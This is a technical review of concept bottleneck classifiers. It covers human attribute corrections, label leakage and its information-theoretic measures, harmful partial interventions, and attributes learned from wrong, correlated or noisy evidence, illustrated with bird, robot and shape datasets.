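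Correcting several groups of bird attributes, such as all the wing colours together, improved accuracy substantially, but the corrected values came from the majority vote for the bird's species, so each one revealed something about the species. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) found that a simple classifier given all the true attributes, but no image, identified every bird correctly. A person looking at a female red-winged blackbird, which is brown, might enter values quite different from the majority vote. Koh and colleagues did leave out attributes that were not visible in the photograph, and they describe the results as optimistic.

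### Birds on changed backgrounds

A network can learn to recognise a bird by its surroundings. To test whether a bottleneck reduces this, Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, each species had its own kind of background. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on forest paths. In the test pictures, the team reassigned the backgrounds, and the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops.

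The ordinary network mislabelled 62.7% of the test pictures, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. This is probably because many species share each attribute. Black wings, for example, appear on many backgrounds in training, so the background predicts "black wings" less well than it predicts the species.

The bottlenecks still mislabelled about half the birds, and their attribute error was about 7%, roughly twice the error on normal photographs. The comparison also leaves out the parallel attribute head, whose shared features learn the same attributes and so might also have made the network rely less on the background. Without it, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the attribute labels. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on which attributes are used and how the photographs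 are changed, and they would not expect it from an arbitrary list of attributes.

### Letting more information through

Even in the original design, a score can contain information beyond the attribute it is named after. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the label rule uses the internal representation from which the model predicts each attribute, rather than the attribute itself. Its alternative, a Minimal CBM, adds a component that predicts each representation from its attribute alone, to discourage the representation from containing anything else.

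Some variants give the label predictor more information than the attribute scores, because a short list of attributes often can't determine the label. A concept embedding model replaces each score with a vector. It computes one vector for the attribute's presence and another for its absence, and predicts how likely the attribute is to be present. The vector for "red wing" could also describe the shape of the red patch. The extra detail helps separate similar species, but the label no longer depends only on the named attributes.

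A side channel carries image features around the bottleneck. Opsahl and Antun built two models with one: the first adds these features to the bottleneck's output, and the second concatenates the two. Their third model predicts attributes at successive layers and passes them to the label rule together with the last layer's features. Opsahl and Antun aimed for accuracy with little data rather than interpretability, and all three models generally beat both an ordinary network and a standard bottleneck. Here too, the label depends on more than the attributes, so correcting an attribute to "red wing" may have little effect on the label, because the side channel can still carry evidence that the wing is black.

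All the models in this comparison predicted the bird attributes badly, with 15 or more mistakes on about half the pictures. Opsahl and Antun kept the pretrained part of their network fixed, which is a more likely cause than the ambiguous CUB labels they blame. Koh and colleagues' models made only about four mistakes per picture with the same processed labels.

Moreau and colleagues describe CT-CBM, a compromise for text classifiers that uses a side channel during training and then removes it. After training, the classifier must again predict the label from the attribute scores alone.

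### Attributes predicted together

A standard bottleneck predicts each attribute separately, although attributes such as a black back and a black belly often occur together. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes several variants that use these correlations. Marton Havasi and colleagues predict the attributes one after another, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. Moritz Vandenhirtz and colleagues model the attributes as random variables with a learned covariance, which measures how they vary together.

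With a covariance, one correction can update several attributes. Suppose two attribute scores have a joint normal distribution with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the first has variance $v$, and their covariance is $s$. If a person sets the first score to $c_1$, the expected value of the second becomes

$$m_2+\frac{s}{v}\,(c_1-m_1)$$

With $v=1$ and $s=0.8$, raising the score for "black back" from −1 to 2 raises the score for "black belly" by 2.4. A person then needs to make fewer corrections, although for an unusual bird with a black back and a white belly, the belly score would be wrongly raised. These connections only link the attributes to each other, so the label still depends only on the attribute scores unless the designer adds a side channel from the image, as Havasi and colleagues also did.

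### Bottlenecks on pretrained models

Labelling 112 attributes on thousands of photographs takes a lot of work. A post-hoc bottleneck starts from a trained network and looks for a direction in its feature space for each attribute, such as one that separates pictures with stripes from pictures without. The pictures used to find these directions can come from another dataset, so the original training photographs don't need attribute labels. The attribute score is how far an image's features lie along that direction, and a new linear rule computes the label from these scores. Some versions add a side channel to recover lost accuracy.

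Many newer models need no attribute labels. A language model receives the class names and proposes attributes for them, such as "long curved beak". A vision-language model, which maps pictures and text to vectors in the same space, then scores each attribute by how similar its text vector is to the image's vector. Label-free CBM and LaBo are well-known examples. Errors in the vision-language model carry over into the scores.

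Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a structural flaw in many of these models. If $z$ is the list of image features, a linear layer $W_c$ computes the attribute scores and a linear layer $W_f$ computes the label scores from them, then

$$W_f(W_c z)=(W_fW_c)\,z=Wz$$

The two layers together are an ordinary linear classifier $W$ on the image features. If there are at least as many attributes as features, with no redundancy among them, then for any $W$ there is a $W_f$ that reproduces it exactly, whatever the attributes are called. Linear bottlenecks that used random strings of letters as attributes scored over 85% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Such a model computes its label from the attribute scores, but the label need not depend on what the attribute names mean.

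Tapli and colleagues' own method, CBM-Suite, adds a nonlinear step to the layers that compute the attribute scores. Accuracy with random words as attribute names then fell by about 25 points on ImageNet100, which they take as evidence that the model now uses the attributes. But accuracy with random words was still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so the names matter more with the nonlinear step, but the label still doesn't depend only on them.

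They also train the label rule to imitate a linear classifier that uses the image features directly. With ResNet-50 as the image network, this raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the direct classifier. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the bottleneck reached 35.4% and the direct classifier 47.3%. With a stronger image network, Perception Encoder, and a different vision-language model, the gap on ImageNet100 shrank to 0.5 percentage points, with 96.1% for the bottleneck and 96.6% for the direct classifier.

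| Dataset | LaBo | Label-free CBM | CBM-Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 81.0% | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.8% | 65.1% | 92.5% |
| Places365 | not given | 43.7% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet | 84.0% | 72.0% | 81.6% |

The figures for LaBo and Label-free CBM come from their original papers, which used other image networks. On ImageNet100, replacing ResNet-50 with Perception Encoder improved one version of CBM-Suite by six points, so the table is weak evidence of which bottleneck design is best. It does show that models with an attribute layer now reach high accuracy on standard tasks.

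Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a list of attributes before training. They convert each picture's 100 highest attribute scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few attributes stand out and reaches its maximum of $\ln 100\approx4.61$ when all 100 score equally. On ImageNet100, the entropy averaged 3.66 for the proposed attributes and 4.57 for random strings. The check can reject an irrelevant list, but it doesn't test whether the attributes that stand out are really in the picture.

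### A tree of small bottlenecks

A linear model can more easily use attributes as arbitrary features when the list of them is long. Wang and Paschke therefore divide the list among the branching points of a tree. They average the image vectors of each class, group similar classes step by step to form the tree, and assign each branching point a few attributes that help tell classes apart. At each point, the model uses only those attributes to compute a probability for each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned correction for that class.

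For example, if the first branching point gives "bird" 0.9 and the next gives "crow" 0.7, the score for "crow" before the correction is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Attributes that distinguish cars from lorries are on another path, so they don't affect this score. Wang and Paschke report that their trees match the accuracy of a flat bottleneck with the same total number of attributes, and gain less from random words. But each branching point is linear, so a small set of scores can also work as arbitrary features. The tree therefore limits how far the label can depend on something other than the named attributes, but doesn't rule it out.

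### Bottlenecks in language models

The same design works for text. A language model turns a document into features, a layer predicts attributes from them, and a label rule maps the attributes to a label. Moreau and colleagues extended this to news items that combine text and a photograph, which their model sorts into categories such as sport. Anthropic's language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the attributes, and other models scored every item on them to produce the training values. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the same pretrained network without a bottleneck.

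Their full method, f-CBM, replaces the linear label rule with a sum of learned curves, one for each pair of attribute and class. Plotting a curve shows how the score for "sport" changes as an attribute becomes stronger. The label depends only on the attribute scores, but joint training can still put extra information into them, so f-CBM adds a loss that penalises this.

A bottleneck is harder to build into a language model that writes text than into a classifier. The language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, and a short list of attributes such as "polite" or "about sport" cannot determine that choice. The bottleneck would need either a very long list of attributes or a side channel, and with a side channel the words would no longer depend only on the named attributes.

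## When attribute scores carry hidden information about the label

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from attribute scores alone, but a score such as 0.83 can encode more than whether the attribute is present. Leakage is information in an attribute score beyond what the true attribute value carries. A model with leakage can predict every attribute correctly and still base its label on information that no attribute on its list describes.

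### One score with two meanings

Suppose a model has to predict a label $y$, which is 1 for half the images and 0 for the other half. Its attribute list has a single entry $c$, "has a crest", which is true of half the birds. Crests are equally common with both labels, so knowing $c$ does not help to predict $y$. Something else in the picture, such as the shape of the beak, determines $y$, but it isn't on the list. Joint training could produce these scores:

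| | $y=1$ | $y=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Crest | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No crest | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Reading a score above 0.5 as "crest" always gives the correct attribute. The label rule can also recover $y$ from the same score, because 0.9 and 0.2 occur only when $y=1$, and 0.8 and 0.1 only when $y=0$. The model is therefore 100% accurate on both the attribute and the label, and the leak can't be detected from either accuracy figure.

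Setting the score by hand does reveal the hidden information. If a person enters 1 for every bird with a crest and 0 for every other bird, then 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1. The label rule now receives only $c$, which contains no information about $y$. Label accuracy falls from 100% to chance (50%), even though every value the person entered is correct.

A linear label rule could not determine $y$ from this score alone, since no single cut-off separates 0.9 and 0.2 from 0.8 and 0.1, but one more score can be enough. Suppose a second attribute always occurs with the crest, and its score is 0.85 when the crest is present and 0.15 when it is absent. Subtracting this score from the first gives +0.05 when $y=1$ and −0.05 when $y=0$.

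### Two measures of leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced two measures based on information theory, and Moreau and colleagues give their formulas. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about $y$ in bits, and the mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. If $c_i$ is the true value of an attribute and $\hat c_i$ is its predicted score, the concept-task leakage is

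$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{\max(0,\,D_i)}{H(y)},\qquad D_i=I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)$$

Here $D_i$ is the number of bits about the label that the score carries beyond those in the true value. In the crest example, $y$ takes two values with equal probability, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true attribute carries no information about the label, so $I(c;y)=0$. The score determines the label completely, so $I(\hat c;y)=1$. The concept-task leakage is therefore $(1-0)/1=1$, the highest possible value.

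Inter-concept leakage compares how much two scores share with how much the true attributes share:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\,E_{ij})}{\sqrt{H(\hat c_i)\,H(\hat c_j)}},\qquad E_{ij}=I(\hat c_i;\hat c_j)-I(c_i;c_j)$$

Suppose the model also scores "has a long tail", which is unrelated to both the crest and the label, using the same four numbers in the same way. Each score takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The two scores share the one bit that encodes $y$, while the true attributes share no information. The inter-concept leakage is $1/\sqrt{2\times2}=0.5$.

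The definition of inter-concept leakage is not settled. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares each score with the true value of the other attribute. The crest score carries no information about tail length, so by this definition the same model has no inter-concept leakage.

A value of zero on both measures doesn't rule out leakage either, because each measure covers only one or two scores at a time. Let $r$ be an irrelevant property of half the pictures, such as a bright background. One score could encode $r$ in its second decimal place, and another could encode whether $r$ equals $y$. Neither score alone would contain any information about the label, and the two scores would share no information, but together they would determine $y$. This example is contrived, and a more common difficulty is that real scores are continuous, so researchers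 can only estimate the mutual information from a limited number of images.

### Early evidence and remedies

Researchers noticed leakage within a year of the original bottleneck design, and Espinosa Zarlenga summarises two studies of it from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, to show that a model can predict an attribute accurately while using features that don't belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the label rule use information about other attributes or the label. Leakage would explain why corrections slightly increased the error of Koh and colleagues' joint model when its attribute loss had little weight.

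One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the label rule receives it. A rounded score can leak information about the label only if the score is wrong. In the crest example, rounding removes all the leakage, but label accuracy falls to 50% because the model had no legitimate way to predict the label. Independent training has a similar effect, because a label rule trained on true attribute values never learns to use small differences between scores.

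Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) instead added a side channel. As Moreau and colleagues describe it, the channel captures whatever the attributes miss, so the scores are less likely to carry extra information. The drawback is that the label then depends on more than the attributes.

Moreau and colleagues' own method penalises leakage during training. Early in training, their model's scores for "athletic performance" differed between news items about technology, music and food, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics. Later the three sets of scores nearly merged. In one experiment, the penalty reduced concept-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered label accuracy only from 98.2% to 98.0%. Replacing the linear label rule with learned curves also reduced leakage, from 0.208 to 0.145, probably because the scores carry extra information about the label when the label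 rule is too simple.

On birds, with the larger of their two networks, Moreau and colleagues' method had a concept-task leakage of 0.045, compared with 0.025 for independent training. This contradicts their statement that their method had by far the least leakage on every dataset. Its low leakage figures are also less impressive because the training minimised almost the same quantity. Their test of corrections is better evidence. On news items, theirs was the only model that kept improving as they corrected more attributes. A model trained with a temporary side channel got worse, and an independently trained one stopped improving and then declined slightly.

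### Giving a model its own answers

With real photographs, it is hard to know whether an attribute list is complete or its labels are correct. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, therefore built a benchmark from drawings of robots, which a model must sort into two types called Glorps and Drents. A known formula assigns the type from body parts such as the mouth, the antennae and the feet. The feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, and they affect the type only by being pointed or flat. The training pictures show only six of the ten shapes.

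One experiment compared two attribute lists. The first has the entry "pointed feet". The second has one entry for each of the six foot shapes in the training pictures, as an annotator who had seen only those pictures might write it. For the 40% of test robots with a new foot shape, all six entries are false, so the second list doesn't show whether their feet are pointed. With the first list, correcting every attribute raised a standard bottleneck's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above the 88% of an ordinary network. With the second, it raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network.

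To test whether a model uses more than the attribute values, they also rounded each selected score to the model's own yes-or-no answer and entered it as if a person had supplied the correction. This changes no attribute value, so a model that used only those values would give the same label. In the crest example, the procedure would lower accuracy to 50%.

The table gives the results for the incomplete second list. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in accuracy on the robots that received corrections. The probabilistic model treats attributes as random variables, and the energy-based model trains attribute detection and label prediction together.

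| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change with its own answers | Change with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage because, until someone corrects an attribute, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its attributes. Its scores therefore don't need to carry hidden information about the label. After a correction, it predicts the label from the attributes, and that switch alone lowers its performance by six points. Low leakage is reassuring only if the label depends on the scores.

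The standard bottleneck shows the opposite mismatch. Its scores leak a little information about the label, but replacing them with its own rounded answers didn't change its accuracy, so its label rule doesn't use small differences between scores. The two measures describe what a score contains, which may be more than the label rule uses. They also come from a single training run, so the order of the first three models could change in another run.

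Skirzyński and colleagues then tried attribute lists that needed no human labelling, including one labelled by the vision-language model CLIP and another written by a language model. With the CLIP labels, a label-free bottleneck lost 14.7 points on the corrected robots when it received true values and 11.3 points when it received its own answers. With the language model's list, it lost 7.8 points either way. Overwriting the scores therefore caused most of the loss, whatever the new values were. Lost information may not be the only cause. Each correction also set a score to an extreme of its usual range, which could disturb the label rule.

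The same pattern appeared in photographs. The table compares accuracy before any correction with accuracy after correcting every attribute, for skin lesions and for 25 bird species from CUB.

| Model | Skin lesions, before | Skin lesions, after | Birds, before | Birds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes labelled by people | 69.0% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 69.7% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 44.5% |

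On birds, the label-free model was more than twice as accurate as the model trained on attribute labels, until it was given those labels. Errors in the labels must account for part of its drop in accuracy, since even the model trained on them reached only 70.6% when given all of them. The bird results also come from one training run. But the label-free model fell to 26 points below the other model's 70.6%, so its scores evidently did not measure the attributes they were named after.

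### Swapping label rules between models

If two models use the same attribute names with the same meaning, the label rule of one should work with the scores of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five bottlenecks from different random starting points and paired the attribute detector of each with the label rules of the others. A large drop in accuracy means that a detector's scores carry information about the label that only its own label rule can use.

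They first tried this on drawings of coloured shapes with ten attributes and five classes. They trained each model jointly and varied the weight $\lambda$ on the attribute loss.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy with own label rule | Accuracy with another model's label rule | Attributes that match the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

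With the smallest weight, the models named almost every shape correctly, but their attributes were no better than coin tosses, and a label rule from another model was no better than guessing (20%). Comparing the attributes with the true values would also have revealed this problem, so the swap was not needed. Swapping is more useful when the rounded attributes are correct. In the crest example, if a second model used the higher number of each pair for $y=0$, its rounded attributes would all be correct, but the first model's label rule would get every label wrong.

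The swap can't detect a code that all the models share. If the second model also used the higher number for $y=1$, accuracy would stay at 100% after the swap. A shared code is plausible when the models have the same design and training pictures, since they may all learn to use the same background as evidence for an attribute.

On the CUB birds with $\lambda=1$, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. This is encouraging, but leaked information could add little on CUB because the attributes alone almost determine the species. With the processed attribute labels, which are identical for every photograph of a species, the label rules classified 99.5% of the birds correctly.

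As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose training one detector with five label rules at once and hiding a random fifth of the scores from each rule. This is meant to keep the detector from encoding information in a way that only one rule can use. At $\lambda=0.1$, accuracy after a swap rose from 26.1% to 48.6%, but the share of correct attributes rose only from 56.6% to 62.3%. The scores became easier to exchange but matched their stated meaning only slightly better. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 worked far better.

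### A case for keeping leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than eliminate it. Attribute lists are usually incomplete, because nobody can foresee every property that matters. If a list for animals lacks "scales", no label rule that uses only the listed attributes can reliably recognise a reptile. The model will then be inaccurate unless the label rule also receives some information from outside the list.

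In an experiment on CUB with only 22 attributes, an independently trained bottleneck classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, whose label rule received the 22 scores and 500 unnamed numbers, reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well. Given one picture with an attribute and one without, each model scored the first higher about 94% of the time.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $C$ be the true attributes, $X$ the image, $Y$ the label, and $R$ the part of the model's representation that stays the same when a person corrects an attribute. The first condition, sufficiency, is

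$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

This means $R$ contains everything in the image that helps predict the label but is missing from the attributes. The second condition, localisation, requires the part that a correction replaces to contain what the attribute itself contributes to the label. The scores of 0.9 and 0.8 in the crest example fail because the correction overwrites the information about $y$. If the model gave the crest a plain 1 or 0 and put $y$ in a separate number, corrections would do no damage.

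To encourage this separation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on the label that the model predicts when it receives the true value of every attribute. Without this loss, hybrid models with many unnamed numbers barely responded to corrections. When the loss was weighted heavily, their accuracy rose as they received more true values, so leakage doesn't have to make corrections useless. For a concept embedding model, the extra loss lengthened training by only about 10%.

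### Correcting only some attributes

That loss applies when a person corrects the whole list, but few people would check dozens of attributes for every picture. Correcting only some of them can do harm even without leakage, because errors in different attributes can cancel each other out. The earlier bird example had three attributes (black body, red wing and crest) and a linear score for each species. Suppose the picture shows a crow, with true values (1, 0, 0), and the model slightly overestimates both the red wing and the crest.

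| Attribute scores | Crow | Red-winged blackbird | Cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction: (1, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Crest corrected: (1, 0.3, 0) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Crest and wing corrected: (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The model starts with the right label. A true statement about the crest changes the label to "red-winged blackbird", and a second true statement, about the wing, changes it back.

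Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied how often corrections do harm on average. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the paper's authors. They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the model's average loss above its value before any correction. They prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't prevent this. In their theorem, the model gets an attribute wrong with some probability $p$ below one half. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency fails by only

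$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which approaches zero as $p$ does. Even so, correcting the attribute can increase the expected squared error by any amount. The theorem leaves open what happens when sufficiency holds exactly, but the definition of benign leakage asks only for approximate equality.

The harm arises because the label rule learns to combine the unnamed numbers with predicted scores, including their typical errors. Correcting the scores without changing the unnamed numbers can produce a combination that never occurred in training.

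The test on CUB used 80 lists of 50 attributes each, with hybrid models trained on every list. The attributes were then corrected one at a time, in 512 random orders. For models trained without an extra loss term, correcting the whole list raised the average loss by 0.0198. For models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Harm was more common when the list left out more of what determines the species.

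The figure of 91.2% sounds worse than it is, since it counts any increase in the loss, however small. The worst increase along the way averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did to the models without the extra loss. Verghese and colleagues reduced it further with a second loss, which penalises every single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$\max\big(0,\;\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}}\big)$$

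With both losses, the worst increase averaged 0.0004, and 51.4% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Label accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The second loss samples corrections at random, but a person would probably start with the attributes that look wrong, so the benefit in real use could differ.

### Whether the attributes still explain the label

A classifier can be accurate and benefit from corrections even if its attributes aren't the reason for its labels. Espinosa Zarlenga offers evidence that the hybrid model uses attributes much like a bottleneck without leakage does. For each species, the five attributes with the largest weights in the hybrid's label rule included, on average, 4.3 of the top five in the independently trained bottleneck. Two independently trained bottlenecks shared 4.5, while a hybrid model without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the bottleneck.

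This comparison covers only the largest weights. The hybrid model also has 500 unnamed inputs, and many small weights can together outweigh five large ones. After several corrections, the hybrid model was more accurate than the independently trained bottleneck with all 22 true values, so the unnamed inputs clearly matter. A more direct test would be to replace them with their averages and count how many labels change.

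The crest example shows that a model can fully satisfy one of the two properties and not the other at all. If the model stores $y$ in a separate number and gives the crest a plain 1 or 0, it meets both conditions for benign leakage exactly. It predicts the crest and the label perfectly, and corrections never do harm. Yet the label depends entirely on the unnamed number and not on the crest, the only attribute the model reports.

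For the same reason, a good response to corrections is weak evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the extra loss but without any loss that tied its internal units to attributes, and the network still learned to improve when it received true attribute values. Training can thus teach a network to use corrections, whatever it relied on beforehand.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the attribute list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The correct label does depend on properties missing from the list, but a prediction is the label the model returns. If the scores contain nothing beyond the attribute values, those values completely determine that label, even when it is wrong. With leakage, the attribute values explain an unknown share of the label.

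A partial explanation can still be useful, for example to a radiologist who wants to correct the model when it misses a bone spur. A hybrid model trained for corrections is the better choice for this, because it is far more accurate. Someone who has to justify a decision by its attributes needs a model whose label depends only on those attributes, and has to either accept its lower accuracy or add more attributes.

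## When attributes are learned from wrong, missing or entangled evidence

Leakage gives an attribute score information beyond the attribute. A score can also fail more simply, by measuring something other than the attribute. A network might report a white tail because the bird's breast is white, or because it was trained on wrong labels.

### Attributes read from the wrong place

Most attributes are visible in only part of a picture. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether networks use that part. They covered one region of a photograph with a black patch and measured how much the attribute scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed. If a network gets the tail colour from the tail, covering the tail should change the tail-colour score a lot, and covering the head should hardly change it.

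The table gives the average change for the CUB birds and for COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which the attributes are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Dataset and model | Attribute's own region covered | Another region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds, probabilistic model | 0.008 | 0.007 |
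| COCO, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, probabilistic model | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On bird images, covering the wrong part of the bird changed a score almost as much as covering the right part. Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embedding models and probabilistic models help, but on birds these models' scores mostly changed less wherever the patch was placed. Only the probabilistic model on COCO clearly improved on the standard bottleneck. Its scores changed three times as much when the patch covered the right region.

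The small changes are weak evidence by themselves, because most attributes are absent from most birds. Covering a brown tail, for example, should leave a low score for "white tail" low. A further test avoids this problem by using only tail attributes with high scores, and even large patches over the tail changed those scores little.

The training data encourage this behaviour. Every CUB photograph of a species has the same processed labels, even if a branch hides the tail. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary augmentation adds more such cases, because a random crop can cut off the tail and leave the label "white tail" in place. A network can fit such examples only by inferring the tail colour from the rest of the bird.

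Raman and colleagues also searched for the change outside an attribute's region that most altered the network's score for that attribute. They used drawings of triangles and squares that varied independently, so one shape gave no clue to another. A seven-layer network named every shape correctly, but the search could still move its scores across the whole scale. Because the search could set the pixels outside the region to any value, it resembles a pixel attack more than a test of which evidence the network normally uses.

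The most promising remedy was more varied training data. Raman and colleagues compared pictures in which an attribute had the same true value but other attributes differed, and recorded the largest difference in that attribute's score. The largest difference fell to 0.14 on both the bird and COCO datasets when training covered half of their attribute combinations instead of a quarter. Adversarial training and a penalty on large weights worked less well. On the drawings, neither brought the largest difference below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

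### Attributes that occur together

The stop sign is the only octagonal German traffic sign and the only one that carries the word "STOP". A network trained on these signs can therefore report "octagonal" by detecting the word, and ordinary test photographs won't reveal the mistake. Farhadi and colleagues suspected that a wheel detector had the same problem and was detecting metal instead.

Raman and colleagues give a formula for how accurate such a detector can be. Suppose $s$ other attributes each provide a clue to the missing one. Each clue appears in at least a share $\beta$ of the pictures and is wrong at most a share $\alpha$ of the time. A detector that uses only these clues can then have an error of at most

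$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With five clues, each present in half the pictures and wrong 5% of the time, this gives an error rate of $0.05+0.5^5\approx 0.08$. The detector would be about 92% accurate without using the attribute. This is only a rough guide, because the second term assumes the clues appear independently.

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) measured the effect with rendered scenes. Each dataset had 10,000 pictures of two to four objects, and the attributes were six shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). In each training set, one pair of shapes always appeared together. The table shows how well the network detected those two shapes in new pictures where they varied independently.

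| Pair that always appeared together | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% |

An accuracy of 43.1% is below chance. The network may have answered "icosphere" whenever it detected a torus. If each test picture contains two, three or four different shapes chosen at random, that answer would be right in about 44% of pictures, those where a torus and an icosphere are both present or both absent.

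With all the training data, accuracy on the icosphere dropped only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9. With less data, accuracy dropped at lower correlations, probably because the network saw too few pictures with only one of the shapes.

Heidemann and colleagues therefore gave those pictures more weight in the loss. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. Reweighting can't help when two attributes always occur together, as on the stop sign, because no pictures show one without the other.

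Correlation between two shapes also lowered accuracy on other shapes. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy on cylinders fell to 80.7%, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each shape restored accuracy on cylinders to 99%, but doing the same for the bird attributes would require 112 networks.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes a fix for trained networks. It looks for a direction in the network's features for each attribute and pushes these directions closer to right angles with one another, so that changing one attribute affects the others less. Correlations between attributes can also be useful. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that human corrections improved accuracy more when attributes were more strongly correlated.

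### Wrong labels from annotators

Suppose annotators flip each attribute label, from present to absent or the reverse, with probability $\gamma$. If $p$ is the true probability that a picture shows the attribute, a network that fits the flipped labels perfectly returns

$$s=\gamma+(1-2\gamma)\,p$$

With $\gamma=0.4$, an attribute that is certainly present gets a score of 0.6 and one that is certainly absent gets 0.4. Both scores are still on the correct side of 0.5, but the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so small errors in learning can put a score on the wrong side.

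Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped the CUB training labels at random to measure the damage.

| Labels flipped | Attribute accuracy | Label accuracy | Label accuracy after correcting every attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At 40% noise, the network still got 85% of the attributes right but almost none of the species. Correcting every attribute by hand raised species accuracy only to 53.1%, so the noise must have damaged the rule for predicting species from attributes as well as the attribute scores.

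The damage was uneven. For a given species, about 23% of the attributes lost more accuracy than average. At 40% noise, the network was 39.6% accurate on these and 98.6% accurate on the rest. Park and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable attributes have more ambiguous meanings, but they may be the ones that the species has. Koh and colleagues' error rate and F1 score imply that an average bird has about a fifth of the 112 attributes. Under heavy noise, a network that has learned little gives each attribute a score near the average of its labels, which is below 0.5 for a rare attribute. It then answers "absent", which is correct for most attributes but wrong for those that identify the bird. Answering "absent" every time would be almost 80% accurate, so the network's overall accuracy of 85.4% is only slightly better.

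Random flips at this rate are an extreme test. Real annotators make systematic mistakes, such as calling reddish-brown feathers red, and a network can learn those patterns. A majority vote within each species removes many random errors but not those that most annotators share.

Park and colleagues try to counter wrong labels during training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It raised label accuracy by 4.7 points with no added noise, 3.9 points at 20% noise and 1.0 point at 40%. Because the gain was largest without added noise, the method seems to improve accuracy in general rather than correct for wrong labels specifically.

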